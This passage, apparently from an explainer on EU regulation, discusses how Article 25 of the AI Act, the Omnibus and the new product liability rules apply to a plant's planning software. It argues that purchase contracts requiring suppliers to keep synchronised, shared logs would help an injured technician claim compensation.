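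Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. The article would not have covered this planner, and the Omnibus does not list it among those the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules. An injured technician may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A complete record would make a claim much easier. The plant can get one if its purchase contracts require all three suppliers to log every offer and order under a shared job number, synchronise their clocks and hand over the logs after an accident.
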